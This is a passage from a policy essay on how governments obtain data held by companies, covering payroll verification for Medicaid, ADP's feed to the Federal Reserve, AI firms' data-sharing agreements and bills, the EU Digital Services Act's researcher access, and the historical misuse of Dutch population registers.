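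Some contracts let Equifax raise its prices during the term. The St. Louis Housing Authority, a customer since 2019, sued in 2024 because it was paying more than the price it had negotiated. Equifax pointed to a clause that gave it a "categorical right" to change prices with 30 days' notice. An agency with such a contract is assured of the data but not the price, and if it has rebuilt its computer systems around the database, it cannot replace the database in 30 days.

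#### Why states do not use their own wage records

States already hold the quarterly wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance. These cover more workers than the Work Number, which includes only participating employers. For years states have used both to check whether people's incomes are low enough for Medicaid. Congress has since made the test harder, and from January 2027 most adults who qualify through Medicaid's expansion in the 2010s will have to show that in a month they either worked, studied or volunteered for 80 hours or earned at least $580. States must check at least twice a year. Parents of children under 14 and people who are seriously ill are among those exempt.

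A quarterly wage record usually shows the total a person earned in three months. If it shows $1,500, the person may have earned $500 each month and never met the income test, or earned all of it in March and met the test only that month. Most states' records do not include hours either, so an official cannot tell whether $500 represents 40 hours of well-paid work or 69 hours at the federal minimum wage. The records are also out of date. Someone who applies in mid-March needs to prove what they did in February, but the newest complete quarter ended in December. Tax data can be up to 18 months old, according to Hartly.

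The Work Number gives gross pay and hours for each pay period, which is much closer to what the rule requires, but the data are still not current. If a worker completes the 80 hours in the last week of April, a state that checks in early May may not find them because the employer has not yet posted the pay. Hartly also describes serious errors. A Virginia homemaker whose identity had been stolen lost her food aid because her report showed jobs in Alabama and Florida at the same time. In 2014 California charged a benefit claimant with fraud over earnings from a restaurant where she had never worked. People can ask Equifax to freeze their report, which protects them from identity thieves but can also leave a benefit office with no evidence that they have a job.

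Mistakes of this kind can cost people their health insurance. When Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, about 18,000 people lost Medicaid in less than a year. Most of the early losses happened because of administrative problems, such as people not being able to open an online account, rather than because people weren't working.

States therefore have to buy better data by a fixed date. Equifax's The Work Number supplies instant information on more employees than any rival, at around $15 a report, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Assessing the Medicaid Work Requirement Vendor Landscape*. Equifax has exclusive contracts with some payroll providers, so competitors cannot buy the same records. Two mortgage lenders sued in 2024, alleging that Equifax had used these contracts to stifle competition. Mark Begor, Equifax's chief executive, told investors that the new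 Medicaid and food aid rules were "a big positive".

Federal funding may make states less careful about the price of data. The federal government pays 75 per cent of the cost of running Medicaid eligibility systems. Where that cost includes wage checks, a state that negotiates a dollar off their price saves only 25 cents.

#### Equifax's case, and the alternatives

Equifax justifies the product by the work it saves. In *Speed Up Your Benefit Determinations with Better Data*, a marketing document for government agencies, the company puts the saving at more than two million hours and says it verified the income or employment of 25.5 million people seeking benefits in 2024. Claimants also benefit if they don't have to provide payslips. But two million hours divided among 25.5 million people is less than five minutes each, and at $15 a report, a state would be paying about $190 for every hour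 saved. This is only a rough check, because the two figures may not cover the same period and the calculation leaves out the value of preventing wrong payments. It suggests that saved time alone would not justify the current price.

A state will pay no more for a report than it would cost to get the facts another way. If a caseworker who costs $36 an hour takes half an hour to check payslips, that limit is $18. A law that requires millions more checks by January raises the limit, because offices cannot hire and train enough caseworkers in time. Equifax can raise its price towards the limit without improving the data.

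Cheaper alternatives limit what data sellers can charge, and some are now available. In consent-based verification, applicants log in to their own payroll account, or to the app of a company such as Uber, and agree to send their records to the state. This also works for gig workers, whom the Work Number does not cover. Digital Public Works, a non-profit, offers such a tool for about $3 per successful check, and the federal Medicaid agency is piloting its own. If half of a state's applicants could use a $3 tool and the rest needed a $15 report, the average cost would fall to $9. Federal officials have also persuaded some suppliers to pledge discounts.

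Relying on workers' consent has drawbacks, since some people will give up at the login page and a payroll company could make outside access harder. But it avoids the main source of Equifax's advantage, because nobody can sign an exclusive contract for records that each worker is free to share. A state could also change the law on its own records. A few, including Washington and Minnesota, already make employers report hours along with quarterly wages.

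### ADP and the Federal Reserve

The payroll processor ADP gave the Federal Reserve more detailed records than it gave anyone else, free of charge. According to the Senate Banking Committee (2025), the arrangement had existed since at least 2018. Each week the Federal Reserve received anonymous data, only a week old, on about 20 per cent of the country's private workforce. Its economists used the data to build their own weekly estimate of employment. In 2019 the chair, Jerome Powell, called the estimate an independent measure that complemented the official statistics.

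The estimate had its greatest success at the start of the pandemic, when it showed large job losses in late March 2020, more than a month before official BLS figures did, according to IMF (2025). Central banks set interest rates every few weeks, so learning of a collapse in employment a month earlier can change a decision.

On 28 August 2025 Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a speech favouring lower interest rates that Federal Reserve staff maintained the weekly measure "in collaboration with the employment services firm ADP". ADP later stopped sending the data. Dayen, a journalist at The American Prospect, first reported this on 21 October, when a government shutdown had already halted the official jobs figures. Dayen's sources said that ADP was unhappy about the disclosure and that Powell had written to ask for the data back.

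ADP has not publicly explained its decision. Its chief economist, Nela Richardson, had told CNBC on 1 October that the arrangement "wasn't a secret", because Federal Reserve documents had referred to it. Roytburg (2025), in *The Fed just lost a key data feed on the job market*, asked Erica Groshen, a former commissioner of BLS, for possible explanations. Groshen suggested that ADP may have found an error in its method and wanted to correct it first, that shareholders may have asked why it was giving valuable data away, or that it may not have wanted people to think it influenced interest rates. Any of these would be a reasonable motive for a company, and none required it to give notice.

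If ADP did object to publicity, the problem would be hard to solve with a better agreement. A central bank has to explain its decisions, and Waller was doing that. A supplier that wants its help kept quiet is asking officials to rely on evidence that they can't cite and that voters and investors therefore can't question.

On 28 October, the day after Warren wrote asking it to publish the data, ADP launched a weekly public series. Financial Planning's *ADP rolls out weekly US payrolls after halting data to Fed* describes the series' timing and design. Every Tuesday, ADP publishes the average weekly change in private employment over four weeks, using records on more than 26 million employees. The series is still running, and showed an average gain of 24,750 jobs a week for the four weeks to 26 September 2026 (ADP, 2026).

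The public can now see a figure that only the Federal Reserve could work out before, but the Federal Reserve has lost detail and speed. Its staff could divide the old data by industry or region and adjust for the mix of firms, while the public series is one national number, published about two and a half weeks after the period it covers. That number is also an average, which hides sudden changes. If employers had been adding 20,000 jobs a week and then cut 200,000 in one week, the next figure would show an average loss of only 35,000 a week.

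Neither ADP nor the Federal Reserve has announced that the private feed has resumed. Other companies' data could not simply replace it. Powell said during the shutdown that private data worked better as a supplement to official figures than as "the main course". For September 2025, ADP estimated that private employers had cut 32,000 jobs, while the investment firm Carlyle estimated that they had added 17,000 and the data company Revelio that they had added 60,000. When BLS published its delayed report in November, it put the gain at 119,000, including government jobs.

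### The Labor Department's agreements

The Labor Department's agreements with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and others are memorandums of understanding, which normally record what the parties intend to do without binding them. The accounts so far do not mention payment, a notice period, or what would happen if a company withdrew.

The agreements are part of a wider project. The government's *AI Workforce Hub* website lists 41 founding partners that have committed to sharing "data and insights" with the department. They include Microsoft, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed, the payments company Mastercard, and Ramp, whose figures on AI subscriptions differ widely from the Census Bureau's. Neither ADP nor Anthropic is on the list. A department official told FedScoop that many of the companies had never shared data publicly or with the federal government in this way.

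The phrase "data and insights" covers monthly counts of people using a chatbot for bookkeeping, which statisticians could compare with official figures, but it also covers a company's opinion on which skills employers will need, which they couldn't check that way. CDO Magazine reported before the hub's launch that the department expected the agreements to inform it about changing workforce needs and help shape AI education. Companies can meet that expectation without revealing much about how people use their products.

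The government and the firms that supply its data may also want the data to show the same thing. Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, doubts that AI will cause widespread job losses and expects it mostly to assist workers, according to Axios. Companies that sell AI have good reason to agree. Figures showing widespread job losses would embarrass both the Labor Department, which publishes them, and the firms that supply them, and either could quietly let a data-sharing agreement lapse.

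The agreements have two advantages over ADP's. Sonderling announced them himself, so no company can withdraw over a governor mentioning them in a speech. They also involve dozens of companies, so the project would survive the loss of one. But the remaining companies might not be able to replace the lost data. If OpenAI left, for example, Indeed's job advertisements could not show what ChatGPT's users were doing.

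### The Workforce Transparency Act

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, want to put voluntary sharing into law. They introduced their bill, S.4476, on 30 April 2026, and the Senate referred it to its health, education, labor and pensions committee the same day. It has not advanced since, according to LegiScan's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). Its supporters include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

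The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would let companies choose to submit totals showing what kinds of task people use AI for, by place and age group, and how this changes over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would run the scheme with the Census Bureau and put combined figures in a public database. The Labor Department would define common categories of task, much as Goldschlag proposed. Companies could also submit two years of past data when they joined. A working group would look for ways to publish official job figures by age and occupation together.

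The bill gives companies a great deal of protection in return:

- Nobody has to take part, and no federal agency may hold it against a company that stays out.
- The data must be at least 91 days old when a company submits them.
- The published figures may not reveal which company supplied what, and the public cannot obtain the submissions under freedom of information law.
- Companies must leave out trade secrets, information about particular customers, and anything that they have defined by contract as confidential.

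The widest exclusion, for confidential information, also covers whatever a company has promised to protect in its own policies. Many of these promises are good for users, and a company should not be able to break them by sending data to the government. But the company writes the policies, so it could exclude a category of data it would rather not share by adding a sentence to its terms of service, and BLS could not object. The only penalty provision lets the department ask a court for an order against a company that has knowingly misrepresented its data. A company that left out an unflattering category and described the rest accurately would face no penalty.

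The 91-day rule removes the speed that makes company data attractive. BLS normally publishes monthly jobs figures in the first days of the following month, but company figures for the second quarter, which ends on 30 June, could not reach the department until 29 September. OpenAI published its second-quarter data in August 2026, so under the bill the government would have received them after the public did.

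If the companies are anonymous, readers can't tell whether a published figure changed because users changed what they do or because a company left. Suppose two companies take part. One reports 600 million work messages a month, of which 10 per cent are about programming, and the other reports 200 million, of which half are. Programming then accounts for 20 per cent of the combined total. If the smaller company withdraws, the published share drops to 10 per cent, although no user has changed what they do. BLS could warn readers that a company had left, but anyone could then compare the totals before and after and work out roughly what that company had reported. The problem would be smaller with many companies of similar size, but a handful of firms dominate the chatbot market.

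The bill's opening findings already state that AI's most immediate effects are on tasks and skills "rather than through the wholesale elimination of occupations", and that AI is contributing positively to economic growth. Both statements may be true, but the database is meant to help people find out whether they are.

### Why some arrangements last

| Arrangement | Who pays | Are data the supplier's main business? | Could a rival supply the same facts? | Result so far |
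|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit panels | The regulator | Yes | Largely, because lenders report to several bureaus | Still running after more than a decade |
| The Work Number | States, with federal help | Yes | Only in part, because of exclusive contracts | Still running, at much higher prices |
| ADP's feed to the Federal Reserve | Nobody | No | No | Stopped in 2025 |
| Labor Department agreements | No payment reported | Not for the AI companies | No | Signed by August 2026 |
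| Workforce Transparency Act | Nobody | Not for the AI companies | No | In committee |

Firms seem more likely to keep supplying data when they are paid for it. Experian and Equifax would lose revenue if they cut off a customer, whereas ADP lost none when it stopped sending free data and may have avoided trouble with its clients. A paid contract also gives the buyer something to enforce. Without one, the Federal Reserve could only write a letter. Five cases are too few to prove the point, and the CFPB's cancelled contracts show that the buyer can still end the supply of paid data.

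A government can better control the price of data it buys when it has a choice of sellers. If Experian doubled the price of its credit panel, the CFPB could ask Equifax or TransUnion for nearly the same sample, and it awarded the current contract in an open competition. North Carolina has no equivalent choice when it buys payroll records from the Work Number, because exclusive contracts prevent rivals from getting some of those records.

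The closer a government's use of data comes to decisions about named people, the more power the seller has over it. A regulator that studies debt can work with any well-drawn sample, so it can do without a particular person's file or wait a few months while it changes supplier. A benefit office must look up each applicant's record that month, and a sample of other claimants would not help. This is one reason for governments to buy data for statistics but collect by law the data they use to decide individual cases.

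The government could do without usage data from AI companies more easily than it could do without wage checks, because nobody loses a benefit if a monthly table is late. But one AI company's data cannot replace another's, since only OpenAI has the record of a conversation with ChatGPT, whereas a borrower's mortgage appears in the files of three credit bureaus. If the Labor Department paid OpenAI for a panel, it would have a firmer claim to the data than it does under a memorandum, and the contract could include a notice period, a fixed price and a duty to explain changes in method. When the contract came up for renewal, though, the department would still have only one possible seller, as the states do.

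A statistical office could depend less on companies by getting some of the data from users. Several chatbots let people download their own conversations. The office could choose people at random, pay them for copies with private details removed, and ask them about their jobs. Many would refuse, and those who agreed would differ from the rest. But the office would know whom it had asked, it could include people who use several chatbots or none, and no single company could end the data series by withdrawing its offer of data.

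## Whether the law can make companies share what they know

A government that pays for data, or asks users for it, needs somebody's consent. Compulsory access laws are meant to remove that need by obliging companies to give data to an authority or to approved researchers. Companies have responded by refusing, by going to court, and by handing over records that satisfy the wording of the law but leave out what the authority wanted. Whether these tactics worked has depended largely on what penalties the authority could impose and how precisely the law described the records.

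### Loan records in China

In 2018 China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, launched a credit bureau called Baihang to collect records from online lenders, which the existing system did not cover. It made eight companies shareholders, including affiliates of Tencent and of Ant, the company behind the payment app Alipay, and expected them to supply their customers' data. In 2019 only three of the eight had agreed to do so, according to Nicole Jao at TechNode, following up a Financial Times report. Tencent and Ant's affiliate Alibaba were withholding loan records. A Tencent employee suggested that the companies might have complied if the central bank had asked for the data itself instead of leaving it to "this arm's-length lower-level body".

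Ant had less to gain from sharing its data than the American lenders that voluntarily report to credit bureaus. It held more consumer credit data than any other company in China, so sharing would mostly have helped its rivals, and a stake in the bureau did not make up for that.

The central bank's position became much stronger in November 2020, when regulators stopped Ant's $37 billion share sale two days before trading was due to start and then ordered the company to restructure. Ant agreed to share some information on the 500 million people who had borrowed through it, but progress was slow. Finextra, a financial news site, reports that Ant said privacy law required each user's consent. The central bank wanted Ant to make consent a condition of using the service, and Ant resisted.

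In September 2021 Ant's small-loans service, Huabei, began sending records to the central bank's credit database every month. South China Morning Post's *Ant Group microcredit service Huabei feeds vast credit data* reports that the records showed when each account was opened, how much credit the user had and used, and whether they had repaid, but not what they had bought or when. These details come from Ant's own statement, and Alibaba owns the newspaper. Users who refused to share their data lost access to Huabei, so the central bank got the consent it wanted.

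China's central bank did not need a new reporting law to obtain Ant's lending records, because Chinese rules already required banks to supply such records. Ant's credit service, Huabei, came under the same rules as a traditional bank through a licensed company, Chongqing Ant Consumer Finance. The change was that regulators had shown they could stop Ant from selling shares and set the terms on which it continued lending. Few democratic governments could halt a share sale of that size and work out the conditions afterwards. Even with this much power, the central bank obtained only the facts it gets from any bank, and Ant kept its records of people's shopping.

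### Rides, rentals and online sales

New York City also used its licensing power, on a smaller scale. Its Taxi and Limousine Commission publishes records of yellow taxi trips going back to 2009. In 2014 it told the bases that dispatch other hired cars to hand over their trip records too. Uber refused, and in January 2015 the commission suspended five of the company's six bases. Uber kept its cars on the road through the sixth and later supplied the records. In 2017 the commission also required the time and place of each drop-off, which it needed to calculate how long drivers had been working. Uber had objected that this would reveal passengers' movements.

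The city then used the data to set pay. Two economists whom the commission had hired, James Parrott and Michael Reich, estimated from the companies' records that 85 per cent of drivers earned less than $17.22 an hour after expenses. From February 2019 the companies had to pay at least

($0.631 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) / utilisation rate

for each trip, where the utilisation rate is the share of drivers' working time that they spend with a passenger. At the original rate of 58 per cent, a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes paid at least $23. At 65 per cent it would pay $20.53, so the companies had a reason to push the rate up. In 2024 Uber and Lyft began locking drivers out of their apps at quiet times. Drivers who were locked out were still waiting for work, but the time no longer counted. The companies could report every figure correctly and still change what it measured, much as French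 householders once built fewer windows to pay less tax. The commission restricted the lockouts in 2025.

Tax offices have similarly extended third-party reporting to online platforms. Since 2023 an EU directive known as DAC7 has required platforms to report what people earn through them from selling goods, letting property or providing personal services. A platform reports each seller's name, address, tax number and quarterly income to one country's tax office, which passes these details to the country where the seller lives or the property is. People who make fewer than 30 sales of goods a year, for no more than €2,000 in total, are exempt. If a seller ignores two reminders to supply tax details, the platform must close the account or withhold payment. The directive relies on the same pressure as China's central bank, since people who want the service have to accept the reporting.

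Airbnb had already fought such a duty in Italy. A 2017 law required it to report hosts' rental income and withhold 21 per cent of it as tax. The EU's Court of Justice upheld both requirements in December 2022, but rejected a third, that Airbnb appoint a tax representative in Italy. A year later Airbnb agreed to pay €576 million to settle Italy's claims for 2017 to 2021. Italy had won, but only after six years in which Airbnb did not withhold most of the tax.

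In 2021 the US Congress required payment companies to report the receipts of any seller who took in more than $600 a year, down from a threshold of $20,000 and 200 transactions. Congress's tax staff expected the change to raise about $8 billion over ten years. eBay, Etsy and other marketplaces lobbied against it, many sellers feared tax bills on second-hand furniture, and the IRS postponed the rule several times. In July 2025 Congress restored the old threshold.

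Companies have to record trips and payments anyway, as they do wages, and authorities can compare those records with others. Governments have found it harder to make a platform share records that it keeps for its own purposes and that nobody outside can check.

### Researchers and the platforms

In 2016 Facebook bought CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading, and let researchers and journalists use it free. Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, used it in 2020 to publish daily lists of the American link posts with the most likes, shares and comments, and right-wing commentators often dominated them. Facebook replied that these counts did not show how many people had seen a post. Its parent company, Meta, closed the tool in August 2024, three months before the presidential election. Meta had offered CrowdTangle voluntarily, as X, formerly Twitter, had offered free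 research access until withdrawing it in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The European Union's Digital Services Act legally requires companies to share data, rather than relying on their goodwill. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine these companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to the companies for publicly accessible data, such as posts that anyone can read. To get internal data, they must first persuade a regulator to recognise them as "vetted researchers".

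To be vetted, researchers apply through an EU portal, and they may submit the application in their own country. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the decision. For most platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator has 80 working days to check seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and show that they need the data to study a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections, public health or children. They must also use the data only for that purpose and publish the results free of charge.

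If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request, and Irish law then requires the platform to provide access, according to the Law Reform Commission's consolidated text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). The platform has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative. The parties can also go to mediation, and the platform can challenge the request in the Irish courts, according to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

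The first applicants, two Dutch-based academics and a colleague, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026 because they failed five of the seven conditions. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, accept much of the blame. They had applied before the regulators published detailed guidance, and they could not prove that they worked at universities because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had treated the application like one for a research grant, but the regulator was making a legal decision that could be challenged in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and data protection officers from the start.

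By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications from researchers seeking access to data under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official told Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that no researcher had yet obtained any data. In September Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators had still approved no applications, according to notes by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. AlgorithmWatch's press release announces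 only that it had requested the data, so Weller's account is probably right.

#### The case against X

The route for public data has been open longer, and the Commission has enforced it once. The Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, €40 million of it for obstructing researchers. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) summarise that X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled their applications badly, limited how much data they could get and for how long, and forbidden them by contract to collect public posts themselves.

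X, its affiliate xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, challenged the fine in three court cases in February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. X also offered a plan to comply. Under the plan, described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access to public data, screen them faster, and stop barring them by contract from collecting the data with software. The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to have its compliance audited. The Commission accepted it in July after clarifying several points and gave X six months.

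If X meets that deadline, researchers will have waited almost three and a half years since its duty began in August 2023. Those who wanted to follow an election in 2024 or 2025 cannot recover posts that people have since deleted. National courts may be quicker. The Berlin non-profit Democracy Reporting International wanted X's public data to look for bot networks and foreign interference around Hungary's parliamentary election. According to Hausfeld's *Data access under the DSA*, written by the lawyers who helped to bring the case, the Berlin Court of Appeal ruled that X had unlawfully refused to provide it. Researchers can therefore sue for public data in Germany without waiting for the Commission to act.

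### Companies define the data

Winning access leaves open what the data will contain. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) points out that the Digital Services Act never defines "data", and argues that companies use this gap to offer only tidy, anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. The act also does not define which posts are "publicly accessible", and Meta has changed its own definition three times since it opened its research service.

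Bekavac, Palmieri and their colleagues tested this in practice. They ran automated accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, recorded every post the platforms recommended, and then requested the same posts from each platform's research service. Instagram's service excludes accounts with too few followers, which alone removed 49.35 per cent of the posts. Stories and live streams disappear within a day, before the services have collected them. Within weeks, between 17.7 and 23.3 per cent of the TikTok posts had also become unavailable, often because they broke the platform's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts.

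Suppose 6 per cent of the Instagram posts a researcher can retrieve contain undeclared political advertising, compared with 14 per cent of those the service leaves out. The researcher would report 6 per cent, although the figure for all the posts users saw would be almost 10 per cent. This is selection bias again, except that the company under study decides which posts are missing.

The platforms also removed information from the posts they did supply. Instagram sends 236 pieces of information about a single post to a user's browser, but *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found only 100 of them in Meta's service for researchers. TikTok gave researchers 32 of 186. Much of the missing information showed the platforms' own decisions, such as labels for AI-generated content and signs that they had made a post harder to share. Researchers could therefore study what users did far more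 easily than what the platforms did to their posts. Earlier, *TikTok's Research API* (2025) found that videos from at least 1 per cent of creators, and almost 10,000 advertisements, were missing from TikTok's service without explanation.

Leaving out some data protects people, since a person with 40 followers may not expect strangers to study their posts. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold data that a company sells. X offered similar access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, which Bekavac and Palmieri consider incompatible with its claim that the data were too sensitive for researchers.

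The researchers found these gaps only because they had collected the posts themselves. A regulator that relied on the company's service alone would have seen a large, well-documented dataset with no sign that half the posts were missing. X's coming audit could miss similar gaps if the auditor only confirms that X has an application form and a fair contract. Someone has to compare the company's data with an independent record, as statisticians do when they check a survey against tax files. This comparison is easier for posts on a public feed than for private conversations with a chatbot, which outsiders cannot collect in the same way.

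### Requests from statistical offices

Article 40 serves researchers, while government bodies can use the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It lets them demand data from companies when they have an "exceptional need". In a public emergency such as a flood or an epidemic, a request can include personal data if non-personal data is not enough. Outside emergencies, authorities can request only non-personal data, and only after trying to get it in other ways, including by buying it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting these powers to emergencies, as part of a package to reduce the burden of EU digital rules. An authority would struggle to present the gradual spread of AI through workplaces as an emergency.

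A 2024 amendment to the EU's main law on statistics gave national statistical offices and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, a legal basis for requesting privately held data that they need for European statistics. Statistical confidentiality applies to whatever they receive. This is the closest European law comes to the reporting duty that Edith Darin proposed, although she would have every large collector publish totals rather than have offices request specific data. A Eurostat survey found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, and an office could in principle ask AI companies for customer figures to add detail.

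A 2016 French law lets the government require companies to hand over their databases instead of answering a survey. Since January 2020 the statistical office, INSEE, has used records from supermarket tills in its consumer price index. Unlike the supermarket websites that Alberto Cavallo used in Argentina, tills also record how much people buy. INSEE had worked with a few willing chains for years before the law made supplying data compulsory, so its staff already knew what the records contained and what to ask for.

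Holiday rental platforms also began by sharing data voluntarily, when Airbnb, Booking, Expedia and Tripadvisor agreed in 2020 to give Eurostat figures on short stays, which official tourism surveys had largely missed. The figures for 2024 covered 854 million nights. An EU regulation that began to apply in May 2026 obliges platforms to report the nights and guests for each registered property, with larger platforms reporting monthly, and gives statistical offices access to the data. The platforms had little reason to resist, because much of the work was already done and the regulation replaced inconsistent local demands. Voluntary sharing can therefore make it easier to introduce a legal duty, if a government acts before a supplier withdraws.

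### Searches, secrets and speech

American companies have stronger constitutional arguments against handing over records. In 2018 New York City passed a law requiring home-sharing platforms to report every host's name, address, bookings and income each month, to find people illegally letting whole flats to tourists. Airbnb and a rival sued, and in January 2019 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, blocked the law before it took effect.

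The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, including searches of a company's records. Engelmayer found that the platforms had good reason to keep customer data private, both from rivals and to keep customers' trust. The city was demanding all the records every month, whether or not it suspected a particular host, and gave the companies no chance to have a neutral official review each demand before they complied. He therefore thought the law was likely unconstitutional. New York and Airbnb settled in 2020, and the city accepted quarterly reports that left out many listings, such as those let for only a few nights.

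The ruling does not threaten every reporting duty. In 1974 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that makes banks report large cash transactions, and employers have reported wages for decades. A court is likely to be more sympathetic to a request for a limited set of facts that an agency clearly needs than to one for the whole customer file. A request for monthly totals, with no names, would be easier to defend than New York's.

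The outcome of a legal challenge can also depend on who brings it. Los Angeles required scooter-hire companies to send it the location of their vehicles almost in real time. In 2019 the city suspended the permit of Jump, Uber's scooter business, for refusing. A rider sued the city, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2022 because riders had knowingly given their locations to the company. Users may therefore have less constitutional protection for such data than the company that collects it.

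New York eventually avoided the problem by regulating hosts directly. Since September 2023, hosts have had to register with the city, and platforms may not take bookings for those who haven't. The city no longer needed Airbnb's records to find illegal lets, but it had to keep a register of hosts, and short-term listings fell by more than four-fifths.

A trade secrecy objection seldom blocks a demand for data completely, but it causes delay and gives the company another chance to narrow the request. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that raises the objection must propose another way of answering, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. American law treats trade secrets as property, but the Supreme Court ruled in a 1984 pesticide case that a company that submits data knowing the government may disclose them cannot claim that the disclosure took its property.

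More recently, companies have challenged reporting laws on free speech grounds. A California law of 2022 required large social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and extremism. X sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies state a position on contested subjects. The state then settled. A law that only required companies to report how many posts they removed would have been safer. A duty to report facts is therefore easier to defend in court than a duty to report judgements, and the answers are easier to check.

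### AI companies and employers

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 5 November 2025. Major companies and federal agencies would report layoffs, hiring and retraining related to AI to the Labor Department, which would publish quarterly figures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025). Companies and agencies would have to judge which of these changes were related to AI. The Senate referred the bill to its health, education, labor and pensions committee the day it was introduced, and in mid-June 2026 wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, still listed the referral as the latest action.

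The bill has the same weakness as the other proposals on AI layoffs. The Labor Department could count the dismissals but could not check the reasons employers gave for them. Since March 2025, New York State's form for announcing a mass layoff has included a box for employers to tick if automation was among the reasons. Employers filed hundreds of notices in the first months, and none of them ticked the box.

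The Hawley-Warner bill would not reach AI companies' usage data either. Some existing rules come closer. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet people's social needs, to report each year from July 2027 how often they referred users to a crisis service. That would give the state a figure on a subject where OpenAI now chooses what to publish. But the count will rise if a company offers referrals more readily, even if no more users are in distress. Companies can also dispute whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

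Courts can compel an AI company to hand over a large sample of its users' conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in November 2025 a judge ordered the company to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would violate its users' privacy, but a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers' lawyers and experts can use the conversations only for that case, so the order doesn't give statisticians access to them. It does show that the company can remove names from a sample this large when it has to.

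The broadest rule is the Digital Services Act, which already makes online search engines publish their average number of monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT's search function was 159.1 million. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first chatbot to be designated as one. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing the risks its service creates and giving researchers access to data, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. The Commission also gains powers to investigate the service, but these are for enforcing the act and do not provide a regular supply of statistics.

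It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many conversations never involve a web search, and the Commission calls the product a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the ordinary chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't count as one, researchers could be limited to ChatGPT's search function.

Public data will be of little help because people's conversations with a chatbot are private. Vetted researchers could ask for internal data, but only to study systemic risks. The act names mental well-being as one of those risks but not employment, so a psychiatrist asking for the error rates behind OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations would have a strong case, and an economist asking how many bookkeepers use ChatGPT would have a weak one. Even if they applied on the first day of the new duties, the Irish regulator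 would have until about May 2027 to decide, and OpenAI could then ask it to change either request to protect trade secrets.

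## Whether governments can be trusted with what companies know

People who favour restraint have reason to welcome regulators' difficulty in getting data from companies, because officials cannot misuse records they do not have. They often point to wartime cases in which governments used population records against the people in them. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases since the nineteenth century in which such records assisted a major human rights abuse, or officials tried to create records that very probably would have. Six are from the Holocaust, and another is the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, where local offices had been sending the capital monthly counts of residents by ethnic group. The list cannot show how often registers lead to abuse, because it leaves out countries that have kept them for generations without abuse.

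### The Dutch population registers

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850, and from 1938 each resident had a personal card recording their current address and any membership of a Jewish congregation. Germany invaded in May 1940. About 104,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews, or 74 per cent, did not survive the occupation, according to Griffioen and Zeller in *The Netherlands*. The share was 38 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France.

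The occupiers first planned to list Jews from the cards. J. L. Lentz, the Dutch official who supervised the registers, told them that the cards did not show how many Jewish grandparents a person had, which was how the Germans decided who was Jewish, and that tracing everyone's ancestry would take years. In January 1941 the occupiers instead ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to fill in a form, and Lentz wrote the instructions. Hardly anybody refused, according to Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, a study of how much this registration mattered. Many people assumed that officials could find the same facts in existing records.

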